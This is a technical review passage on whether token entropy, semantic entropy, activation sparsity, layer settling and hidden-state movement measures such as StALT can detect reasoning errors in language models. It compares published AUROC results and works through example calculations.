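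Measuring entropy at the tokens where errors tend to occur may work better than averaging it over all tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that incorrect tokens often had higher entropy than correct ones at the points where long chains of simple steps typically go wrong. They built a correction method that switches off one attention head when entropy crosses a threshold. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks. With a perfect error detector in place of the threshold, the same kind of repair gained about 20 points, roughly three times as much.

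### Confident errors

A threshold on token entropy can't catch an error that the model writes with the same certainty as its correct answers. The number of such errors depends on the entropy below which an answer counts as confident. In Liu's GSM8K test, 15% of the wrong answers were among the 30% of answers with the lowest entropy, and 22% were in the lower half. On TruthfulQA, right and wrong answers had almost the same entropy, so hardly any threshold could separate them.

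Asking the model whether its answers are true doesn't help on these questions. When Liu had it label its own TruthfulQA answers, it labeled 89.7% of them true, but only 41.9% were correct. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.427, which is worse than guessing.

Some confident errors may come from a mistaken belief the model has learned, in which case low entropy accurately reflects that it would give the same answer every time. In other cases, the model is capable of the right answer. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions at various points, added a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This recovered about 15% of the failures, although the added words didn't indicate where the mistake was. When the cut came after 90% of the solution, resampling from that point without the added words recovered almost none. The experiment did not select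 solutions by entropy, so we don't know how many of the recovered errors were confident ones. It does show that a model may complete a wrong solution without visible signs of trouble and still be able to correct it.

Training on human preferences can make the problem worse by reducing entropy overall. Liu found that Mistral-7B's mean token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after training on example answers and 0.776 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The standard deviation across questions fell from 0.312 to 0.179. An alarm threshold set at the base model's mean would be more than two standard deviations above the final model's mean, so the alarm would almost never sound.

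*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports the most extreme result, from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters answering yes/no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 model-dataset combinations, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits (about 0.007 nats), whether the answer was right or wrong. Mudgal explains that small models skip the reasoning and write a short answer such as "A" or "Yes", giving each token a probability above 0.999.

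This explanation is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The models often gave different answers when Mudgal asked them the same question repeatedly. If each of five tokens in a response had a probability above 0.999, the chance of any variation across five responses would be less than 3%. Some responses may have been longer. In a response of 120 tokens, a single token with an entropy of 1 bit raises the mean by only 0.008 bits, so the mean would barely change even if that token decided the answer. In that case, averaging caused the failure, and the entropy of the answer token alone might have worked. The study used only 20 to 50 questions per combination, so it is best read as a warning about mean entropy on short answers.

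### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between complete answers. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness. A program then groups the answers by meaning and calculates entropy from the share of answers in each group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group, so differences in wording no longer count as uncertainty.

For multiple-choice questions, grouping answers only requires comparing letters. In one of Mudgal's examples, a model with half a billion parameters gave the wrong answer, D, with a token entropy of zero. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 bits for five samples. The semantic entropy exceeded the threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. For free text, a common method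 is to have a second model test whether two answers imply each other.

Passing uncertain questions to a larger model in this way raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure is a poor measure of semantic entropy itself because much of the gain depends on the larger model. The same small model gained an average of 26 points with one larger model and 3 with another. In the best case, accuracy on four-option questions rose from 15% to 65%. The starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the small model had trouble with the format as well as the content.

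Semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute. Mudgal's system used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. A reasoning model has to generate five full traces to produce five samples, and the samples can't be compared until all the traces are finished.

Like answer entropy, semantic entropy is zero for an error that appears in every sample. Gemma3-1B made such errors in Mudgal's tests. Its semantic entropy stayed near zero, so the system had no signal to call the larger model.

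Liu calls this response homogenisation and argues that preference training causes it. On TruthfulQA, all ten samples fell into a single group for 40% of questions. On these questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 because every score is the same, while token entropy reached 0.603. A comparison on 200 questions supports Liu's explanation. Qwen3-14B gave a single group for 1.0% of questions as a base model and for 28.5% after tuning. Other training recipes had much smaller effects, with the tuned version of Mistral-7B staying at 1.0% and a Llama model trained with the Tulu-3 recipe reaching only 0.5%.

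The 40% figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu merged two answers if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, which could put "it is safe" and "it is not safe" in the same group. Grouping by similarity of embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, raised the share from 40% to 79%. On the 200-question subset, grouping with models that test whether answers imply each other produced a single group in only 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs. The share also fell when longer answers were allowed, from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200, in a test on 50 questions. Homogenisation occurs in at least some tuned models, but anyone who wants to use semantic entropy has to measure homogenisation for their own model and type of answer.

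Over all 790 questions, token entropy from a single answer had an AUROC of 0.599, while semantic entropy had 0.542 or 0.548, depending on the grouping, despite using ten samples. These results come from one benchmark of popular misconceptions, where consistent errors are especially likely. Liu obtained 0.625 to 0.639 for semantic entropy with Mistral-7B and longer answers.

### Comparing traces of the same problem

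*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) makes the strongest case for using token confidence during generation. The method needs many attempts at the same problem but doesn't finish them all. The model first writes a few complete traces as a warm-up. For each trace, a program averages token confidence over a sliding window and records the lowest average. The program uses these values to set a threshold for that problem. The strict version bases the threshold on the most confident 10% of the warm-up traces, and the lenient version uses the most confident 90%.

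The model then writes further traces, and the program stops each one as soon as its current group falls below the threshold. The program counts each completed trace as a vote for its answer, giving more weight to more confident traces. Sampling ends when one answer has a large enough share of the vote or the budget runs out. Stopping a trace early saves the tokens it would have used, and any gain in accuracy comes from keeping weak traces out of the vote.

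This design avoids several of the problems described above. Because the threshold comes from the same model and the same problem, it doesn't matter that entropy is generally lower in tuned models or higher on hard questions. Using the lowest group keeps a short stretch of low confidence from being averaged away over a long trace. A false alarm also does little harm, since other traces remain to supply the answer. If later traces resemble the warm-up, the strict version stops roughly nine in ten of them, including many that would have ended correctly. A monitor for a single trace could not tolerate that many false alarms.

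The size of the group limits how quickly the method can react. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the original group size as 2,048 tokens. That is longer than most solutions to grade-school problems, and the paper reduced the group to 64 tokens for its own tests on GSM8K. A large group smooths out harmless spikes at words such as "Wait", but a brief drop in confidence at an incorrect step hardly changes its average.

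Confident errors are also a problem for the vote. If the most confident traces make the same mistake, the threshold removes less confident traces that might have reached a different answer, and the weighting gives the wrong answer a larger majority.

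## What do saturation and sparsity measure, and do they change when reasoning fails?

"Saturation" has several meanings. A single unit is saturated when its output barely responds to its input. A stack of layers is saturated when the prediction stops changing before the last layer. In the title of the AIME study by Oladri and colleagues, "saturation" refers to runs that use up their token limit. "Sparsity" has two common definitions, which can rank the same hidden states in opposite order.

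Sparsity tends to rise with the difficulty of a question, but tests have found no consistent link between sparsity and wrong answers. Attention entropy was a better indicator of errors in the same tests, because it fluctuated more in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Unit saturation

Older neural networks often used activation functions that squeeze every input into a fixed range. The tanh function, for example, always gives a value between −1 and 1. Its slope, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input x, is

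slope = 1 − tanh²(x)

A tanh unit is saturated when its output is so close to 1 or −1 that its slope is nearly zero. At an input of 0.5, the output is 0.46 and the slope is 0.79. At an input of 3, the output is 0.995 and the slope is only 0.01, so the unit is saturated. A simple saturation score for a tanh network is the share of units whose output is above 0.95 or below −0.95. A sigmoid unit's output, s, ranges from 0 to 1, and its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 in the middle of the range and close to zero at both ends.

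Saturation mattered mainly for training. Training changes a unit's weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function, so a saturated unit learns very slowly. Saturation could in principle also matter for monitoring, because later layers receive nearly the same value for quite different inputs. For example, tanh gives an output of nearly 1 for inputs of both 3 and 6.

The score doesn't transfer well to current models. Many of them use the SiLU function, which multiplies the input by its own sigmoid. Large positive inputs don't saturate SiLU. At an input of 8, it gives about 8 with a slope of about 1. Large negative inputs do saturate it, and at −8 it gives about −0.003 with a slope of almost zero. A saturated SiLU unit is therefore an inactive one, so counting saturated units amounts to measuring activation sparsity.

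Models such as Llama and Qwen also multiply the SiLU output by a second value computed from the same hidden state. If the SiLU output is 8 and the second value is 0.001, the product is 0.008, so the unit contributes almost nothing even though its activation function is far from saturation.

Softmax, which converts attention scores into shares, can still saturate the way a sigmoid does. If a token's attention share is a, the slope of that share with respect to the token's score is a(1 − a), as it is for a sigmoid with output a. When a reaches 0.99, small changes in the score barely change the share. Attention entropy is close to zero in this state, so it already measures this kind of saturation.

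### Layer settling

A method called the logit lens shows what a model would predict partway through its layers. It takes the hidden state after each layer and applies the matrix that normally follows the last one. For the prompt "7 × 8 =", the most likely token might be "the" after layer 10, "54" after layer 16, and "56" from layer 20 to layer 28, so the prediction settles at layer 20.

Another measure is the size of the change in the hidden state from one layer to the next, divided by the size of the hidden state before the change. A small ratio means that the layer changed the hidden state little. The two measures can disagree because the hidden state may keep changing while the top-ranked token stays the same.

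*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the full set of next-token probabilities. For each token, it measures how far the probabilities after each layer are from those after the last layer, and records the layer at which the distance becomes small enough. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if that layer is at or after ρ × L, rounded up, where L is the number of layers and ρ is a chosen depth fraction. With 28 layers and a ρ of 0.85, this means layer 24 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.

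This takes a lot of computation. For a model with 3,584 entries per hidden state and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each use of the final matrix requires about 540 million multiplications. Applying it after 27 additional layers takes about 14.5 billion, roughly twice what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process the token. Comparing neighbouring hidden states takes almost no computation by comparison.

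Layer settling is also used in early exit, which saves computation by skipping the remaining layers once the prediction seems final. (This differs from ending a reasoning trace early, which saves tokens.) At layer 20, there is no way to be sure that "56" will still be the top prediction at layer 28, so early exit needs a stopping rule, such as stopping when the hidden states at two neighbouring layers are nearly identical or when the top token's probability passes a threshold.

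An early exit succeeds if the skipped layers would have produced the same token. If the full model would wrongly write "54", for example, stopping at layer 16 with "54" counts as a success. A good early-exit rule therefore provides little evidence about whether the model is right.

It isn't even clear whether a monitor should flag high or low values of the measure. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* interprets late settling as extended thinking, which suggests flagging a low ratio. But a token may also settle late because two candidates are nearly tied, and in that case the monitor should flag a high ratio. A mistake that the model learned in training could settle as early as a correct fact. A near-tie that lasts to the final layer also raises token entropy, so a test would have to compare layer settling with token entropy on the same errors to find out whether layer settling adds anything.

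### Two definitions of activation sparsity

One definition of activation sparsity counts the values close to zero:

cut-off sparsity = number of values between −c and c / number of all values

Wang and colleagues use this definition with a cut-off c of 0.01. The other definition asks how much of the total "energy", meaning the sum of the squared values, comes from the largest values:

top-k energy = sum of squares of the largest k% of values / sum of squares of all values

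Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) mainly use this second definition in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, with k set to 5 or 10. They also report effective rank. To compute it, they treat each value's share of the energy as a probability, take the exponential of the entropy of these shares and divide by the number of values. A low effective rank means that a few values hold most of the energy.

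Consider a vector with ten entries, one of them 3.0 and the other nine 0.1. None of the entries is within 0.01 of zero, so the cut-off sparsity is 0%. But the largest entry accounts for 9.00 of the total energy of 9.09, which gives a top-10% energy of 99%. By the first definition the vector isn't sparse at all, and by the second it is almost as sparse as possible. Two variations show where the definitions differ:

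| Ten entries | Cut-off sparsity (c = 0.01) | Top-10% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 3.0, nine of 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 0.11 |
| The same vector divided by 20 | 90% | 99% | 0.11 |
| Five of 1.0, five of 0 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |

Dividing the vector by 20 raises the cut-off sparsity from 0% to 90% but leaves the other two scores unchanged. Hidden states often grow from layer to layer, so a fixed cut-off of 0.01 can give lower sparsity in later layers even if the energy is distributed in the same way. Of the vectors in the first and last rows, the one with five zeros is sparser by the cut-off but much less sparse by top-10% energy.

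High sparsity is also normal in some parts of the network. Jin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that only a small fraction of feed-forward units respond to any given token, and that this sparsity increases with model size. A monitor would have to detect a departure from that normal level.

### Sparsity and attention entropy in right and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested sparsity and attention entropy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to three multiple-choice benchmarks: SciQ (school science), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They prompted the model to identify the relevant facts before analysing the question, and recorded both scores at each generated token in layers 3, 14 and 22.

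Attention entropy is the entropy of the attention shares that a token gives to the tokens so far. It is zero if all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, ln n, if the attention is spread evenly over all n tokens. Wang and colleagues average the shares over all heads of a layer before they compute the entropy. If one head attends only to the "7" and another only to the "8", each has an entropy of zero, but the averaged shares have an entropy of 0.69. A rise in the score can therefore mean that individual heads have become less focused, or that they focus on different tokens.

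The average level of either score often failed to separate right from wrong answers. Attention entropy fell more clearly towards the end of right answers, but the difference was modest and came too late to be much use as an early warning. Right and wrong answers differed more clearly in how much attention entropy fluctuated within each answer, measured as the standard deviation over 101 positions. Entropy fluctuated more in wrong answers in layers 3 and 22 on all three benchmarks, and also in layer 14 on MathQA and LogiQA.

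For SciQ, the team reports effect sizes as Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random wrong answer has the higher value, minus the chance that a random right answer does. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts it into an AUROC:

| Layer | Fluctuation of attention entropy, AUROC | Fluctuation of activation sparsity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 22 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

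At its best, attention entropy nearly matches Liu's result for token entropy on grade-school maths. The estimates are probably rough, though, because there may be fewer than 60 wrong answers. In a separate evaluation by the same team, the model answered about 94% of the 1,000 SciQ questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested only whether sparsity fluctuated *more* in wrong answers, and found no evidence of this on SciQ. But the 0.37 for layer 3 in the sparsity column means that it fluctuated *less*. That value is about twice as far from 0.5 as the 0.57 for attention entropy in layer 14, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so a test for less fluctuation would probably have found a difference. On MathQA and LogiQA, sparsity fluctuated differently in right and wrong answers, but only in some layers. Sparsity may carry some information about errors, but anyone using it in a monitor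 would need to know beforehand which layer to read and whether more or less fluctuation indicates an error.

Answer length could explain part of the result for attention entropy. The maximum entropy is ln n, where n is the number of tokens so far, so it grows as the model writes. After a prompt of 100 tokens, it rises from 4.6 to 4.8 over an answer of 20 tokens, but to 6.2 over an answer of 400. If wrong answers are longer, their attention entropy can change more even if the reasoning is no less stable. The researchers chose SciQ partly because its short, similar questions limit differences in length. Dividing each value by its maximum would test this explanation more directly.

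A live monitor would have to compute the standard deviation over the tokens so far, and the experiment doesn't show how early the difference appears. Attention entropy also ignores which tokens receive the attention. The spectral measures in the next section take this into account.

### What a shared final token does to sparsity

Wang and colleagues also measured sparsity before the model wrote anything. They gave it the questions from 24 benchmarks without any instructions and read the hidden state at the last token of each question. In the lower layers, average sparsity differed noticeably between benchmarks. LogiQA, TruthfulQA and PIQA (a test of everyday physical common sense) had the highest values, while the maths benchmarks were in the middle.

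Differences in sparsity between benchmarks may reflect the kind of thinking the questions require, but the researchers also checked simpler explanations, using average sparsity over layers 0 to 3. Sparsity had a moderate rank correlation with prompt length (0.43) and almost none with the share of tokens containing digits or mathematical symbols (−0.09). Prompt length wasn't the main cause of the differences, since the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order when the researchers estimated their sparsity at equal prompt length (rank correlation of 0.92 with the original order).

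The original order of the benchmarks depended mostly on the last token of the prompt. The researchers ended every prompt with a line break and "Answer:", which added no information about the questions. The benchmarks became more alike, and the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.37. With 24 benchmarks, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

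This makes sense because a transformer's first hidden state is the embedding of the current token, and that token still strongly influences the hidden state a few layers later. If questions in one benchmark end with a question mark and those in another end with a full stop or an answer option, the measurement reflects that difference. Sparsity in these layers didn't differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the suffix.

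The control applies to the lower layers before the answer begins, and it doesn't directly test the comparison of right and wrong answers. But it suggests a problem for any monitor that reads sparsity while the model writes, because the score may change with each new token, whether a digit, an equals sign or "Wait". A sudden jump could mean only that the model has started a new line. Comparing values at the same kind of token, such as the full stop at the end of each reasoning step, would reduce this problem.

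### Harder questions have sparser hidden states

Jin and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the last layer. They asked models for an answer without written reasoning and measured the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, whose problems have five difficulty levels, the correlation between level and sparsity was above 0.89 in absolute value for each of three measures. Sparsity also increased in their other tests of difficulty:

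- They raised the number of options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and 20 by adding plausible wrong answers.
- They gave the model a text that contradicts what it learned in training, for example one that defines a "random variable" as a named container in a program.
- They lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens without changing the question.

The suffix effect probably doesn't explain the maths result. Every prompt in those experiments ended with the same wording, so the last token didn't vary with difficulty. The studies also looked at opposite ends of the network. Jin and colleagues found that the pattern is clear only near the output and may reverse in earlier layers.

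To explain the pattern, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts. In the largest one, with 1.3 billion parameters, top-5% energy on training examples rose from about 27.5% to about 32% during training, then fell to about 28%. They suggest that a model first relies on a few strong features and later spreads its representation of familiar material over many dimensions. Unfamiliar material doesn't reach that later stage, so the hidden states it produces remain sparser.

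Top-5% energy differed much less between easy and hard questions than it did over the course of training, which moved it by about 4 percentage points. After 2,500 steps, the same model answered 81% of memorised questions correctly but only 38% of the hardest ones, yet its top-5% energy was 29.6% for the memorised questions and 30.1% for the hardest. An alarm threshold set for one version of a model could therefore easily be useless for the next. In the smaller transformers, the pattern was absent or inconsistent.

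### Why a sign of difficulty is not yet a sign of error

Jin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.915 between sparsity and accuracy across difficulty levels on MATH-500. Averaging about 100 problems per level removes most of the variation between individual problems, which an error monitor has to deal with. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for such a monitor than its size suggests.

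Sparsity is only weakly related to the difficulty of individual problems. On DeepMath-103K, a large collection of maths problems with difficulty scores, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so sparsity accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in difficulty. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative. The researchers say the effect may not be obvious in single examples.

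Even a perfect measure of difficulty can't distinguish right from wrong answers to equally hard questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy, and a sparsity score takes one value for every easy question and a higher value for every hard one. The 60 wrong and 140 right answers form 8,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 4,500 pairs, and another 3,400 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 6,200/8,400, or 0.74, even though the score can't distinguish the 50 wrong answers to hard questions from the 50 right ones.

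Sparsity at the end of the prompt is also limited because it gives one value before the reasoning starts, and that value can't change when the model later makes a mistake. A system could use it to decide in advance whether to give a question more time or a stronger model. To detect a failure as it happens, a monitor would have to keep measuring during the reasoning trace, but Jin and colleagues found the sparsity pattern noticeably less stable when models wrote out their reasoning.

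Strange input can also change sparsity, even when it doesn't make the question harder. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B received simple questions, such as what colour a mango's flesh is. Top-5% energy averaged 57% when a related sentence came before the question, and 76% when a random word such as "Promotion" did. This 19-point difference is much larger than the 6-point shift that contradictory texts caused in Qwen2.5-3B.

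The researchers use sparsity as a measure of difficulty to choose worked examples for a prompt, selecting those that resemble the new question in topic and sparsity. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an earlier selection method, a difference of seven problems out of 500. The researchers leave the link between sparsity and factual errors for future work, but say hallucinations may accompany either unusually low or extremely high sparsity.

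Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using trained probes on models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A sparsity formula can fail where a trained probe succeeds, but the same comparison would test it fairly.

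*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It sampled several responses per prompt and kept a running count of the different neurons each response activated. Right answers activated substantially fewer neurons than wrong ones, even when compared at the same number of tokens. This result points in the opposite direction from the link between sparsity and difficulty. The proposed explanation is that a failing response keeps switching strategies and activates new neurons each time.

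By this measure, wrong answers are *less* sparse. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how concentrated the energy is in a single hidden state before the answer, while the other concerns how many different neurons are active over a whole response. But treating both as "sparsity" would lead to opposite alarms. The neuron count is the better candidate for live monitoring, since it accumulates as the model writes and doesn't depend only on length. However, the evidence for it comes from preliminary experiments and concerns final answers, so it doesn't show whether the count rises at the first wrong step.

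### Weights cannot flag a single failure

Weight sparsity is the share of a model's weights that are zero or near zero. Researchers have mostly studied it as a way to make models smaller. According to the review by Jin and colleagues, versions of the language model BERT with 40% to 90% of their weights removed performed about as well as the originals on later tasks.

Weight sparsity can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, because the weights are the same for every answer. Every answer therefore gets the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of any other formula that uses only the weights.

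Such formulas can compare one model with another. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, examines the distribution of eigenvalues in each layer's weight matrix, which indicates how strongly a few directions dominate the matrix. It fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues and uses the exponent as a sign of how well the layer is trained. Martin, Peng and Mahoney applied this approach to hundreds of published models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021). They found that power-law measures distinguished well-trained models from poorly trained ones better than simple measures of weight size did.

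Larger tests of this kind of measure gave mixed results. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) and tested whether over 40 measures, some of which also use the training data, could predict performance on new images. Some measures were promising, but others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) then showed that measures with good average results could still fail badly under particular training conditions.

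Averaging activations over many prompts also produces one score per model, with the same limitation. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It measured the lowest average token entropy each model reached on unlabelled text, and two scores for how many dimensions its hidden states use. All nine correlations between these three scores and three benchmarks were negative (about −0.32 to −0.75), but only one was statistically significant. With nine tests and no correction for multiple comparisons, one significant result could easily be chance.

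Model size complicates even this comparison, because the lowest entropy had a correlation of −0.85 with log parameter count, and larger models usually do better on benchmarks anyway. The scores may still show differences that accuracy doesn't. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar results on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's hidden states used far fewer dimensions. Chakraborty and colleagues see the scores as a complement to benchmarks when choosing a model, but comparing models this way doesn't help a user judge a particular answer.

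Attention "weights" are activations despite their name, so their entropy can change when the reasoning changes. Gate settings, which control how much of a signal passes through, can also change because they depend on the current hidden state, even though the weights that compute them are constant.

Mixture-of-experts models use gating on a larger scale. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. If the router always selects 8 of 128, then 94% of the experts are inactive at every step, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The share of inactive experts is therefore as uninformative as weight sparsity, but the selected experts and the router's scores for them do vary from token to token. Jin and colleagues tested only models without such routers and say it remains open whether their link between sparsity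 and difficulty holds for mixture-of-experts models.

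## Do measures of hidden-state movement and attention structure do better?

On mathematics, the best measure of hidden-state movement detects errors better than token entropy does, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on grade-school problems in the models where it works best. But counting the tokens in the trace works about as well, and the measure does no better than entropy on knowledge questions. The apparently stronger evidence for attention structure comes from a set of proofs in which the valid and invalid ones mostly have different authors, so the measure may be detecting authorship rather than validity.

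### Movement from token to token

Furuya and Tanimura call their score StALT, short for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. It combines two distances. The token-to-token distance is how far the hidden state at one layer moves from the previous token to the current one. The layer-to-layer distance is how far a token's hidden state moves from one layer to the next. The layer-to-layer distances set the weight of each layer in the average:

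weight of a layer = exp(its layer-to-layer distance) / sum of exp(layer-to-layer distance) over all layers

StALT = average over all tokens of the sum of (weight × token-to-token distance) over the layers

Suppose a model has three layers with layer-to-layer distances of 1, 2 and 6 and token-to-token distances of 4, 5 and 10. The third layer gets 97.6% of the weight, so this token scores 9.9, whereas a plain average would give 6.3.

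The weighting is even steeper with real hidden states. Using only the layer with the largest change at each token shifted the AUROC on MATH-500 by less than 0.001 in all five reasoning models, so StALT is close to using a single layer per token. The choice of layer still matters, since weighting all layers equally lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.74 to 0.67.

A high score is supposed to indicate that the model is doing a lot of internal computation, which should help on problems that need many steps. The researchers tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark that they divided into STEM and other subjects. These are the average AUROCs for each group of models:

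| Test | Qwen3: StALT | Qwen3: token entropy | Qwen3: token count | Other two: StALT | Other two: token entropy | Other two: token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

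In the Qwen3 models, StALT clearly beats token entropy on mathematics and STEM questions, but not on subjects such as history and law. When StALT beats token count, the margin is small. It does so in only two of the ten combinations of a reasoning model and a mathematics test. In SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, token count is better on average in every test.

StALT is an average per token, so it doesn't grow just because a trace is longer. It could still correlate with length, because these models tend to write shorter traces for problems they get right. The researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces into groups of similar length, and StALT separated right from wrong answers within the groups. This suggests that it measures something besides length. But the groups were coarse, so length could vary within them, and the test covers only one model on one benchmark.

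The researchers also conclude that the size of the movement matters more than its direction, because a version based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, performed much worse. On GSM8K, this version had an AUROC of 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. However, cosine similarity falls as the hidden state turns further, so an AUROC far below 0.5 is expected if larger movements go with right answers. With the sign reversed, the AUROC is 0.84, slightly above StALT's 0.81. On MATH-500, the reversed value is only 0.64, compared with 0.74 for StALT, so the size of the movement seems to add information on harder problems.

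### Five false alarms per hundred right answers

Furuya and Tanimura also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall. All scores are oriented so that higher values predict correctness, so the positive class is evidently the right answers, and the rate is the share of wrong answers that still pass when the threshold lets 95% of the right ones through. It is above 0.8 in 14 of the 25 combinations of reasoning model and test.

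Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of errors a monitor would catch while also flagging 5% of right answers. For the Qwen3 models on the two mathematics tests, StALT would catch 31% to 43% of the errors, compared with 7% to 29% for token entropy and 35% to 45% for token count. On GPQA-Diamond, StALT would catch only 7% to 14% across the five reasoning models.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and StALT performs at its best level on mathematics. StALT would flag 43 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. About half of its alarms would be false, and it would miss more than half of the errors, but it could still be useful for deciding which answers to check again.

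### How early StALT can tell

An early warning has to work on a partial trace. When the researchers used only the first half of each trace, the AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.67 to 0.75 in the Qwen3 models, close to the 0.69 to 0.78 for full traces. With only the first quarter, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.69, and the threshold that flags 5% of correct answers caught only 16% to 18% of errors.

Even these figures are somewhat favourable to a live monitor, because nobody knows where the first quarter ends until the trace is complete. The first quarter is 3,000 tokens in a 12,000-token trace but only 500 in a 2,000-token trace. If wrong traces are longer, the metric is also computed from more text for wrong answers than for right ones. A test at fixed token counts would avoid this problem.

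At least StALT's signal comes from the thinking, where an interruption could still help. On MATH-500, StALT did nearly as well on the thinking alone as on the full output, and much worse on the answer text that follows. Zhao and colleagues found that mean surprisal, by contrast, was more informative in the answer text.

### Movement from layer to layer

An older approach ignores the order of the tokens. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2025) averages the hidden states of all generated tokens at each layer. This gives one point per layer, and the points form a path from the model's input to its output. Each step along the path has a length and an angle. The simpler of the two Chain-of-Embedding scores, CoE-R, is

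CoE-R = average over steps of (step length / distance from start to end − step angle / angle from start to end)

The score is high if the path has long steps and doesn't turn much. The other version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with that length and angle, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the number of layers.

The formula needs no labels, but the meaning of its values changes from model to model. In Furuya and Tanimura's tests on GSM8K, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, so a high value tends to go with right answers in the first model and wrong answers in the second. Either direction could be useful, but finding out which one applies requires labelled answers from the model being monitored.

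*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a related measure of layer-to-layer step length. On the 2025 AIME, the measure's AUROC was 0.80 in a distilled DeepSeek model and 0.30 in Qwen3-14B.

### Direct and wandering traces

Vilas and colleagues instead follow the hidden state over long stretches of text. They divide a reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment, which smooths out the differences between individual words. They then compute three scores, which they call Latent-Trajectory signals, at each layer and average them over all layers:

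- Net Change is the distance between the first and last segment, divided by the number of segments.
- Cumulative Change is the sum of the distances between neighbouring segments.
- Aligned Change is the average cosine similarity between each step and the overall movement from the first segment to the last.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and a trace has three segments. A direct trace goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (6, 0). Its Net Change is 6/3 = 2, its Cumulative Change is 6 and its Aligned Change is 1. A wandering trace goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (6, 0). Its Net Change is still 2, but its Cumulative Change is 10 and its Aligned Change is 0.6. The hypothesis is that successful reasoning makes large, direct progress, while failing reasoning wanders.

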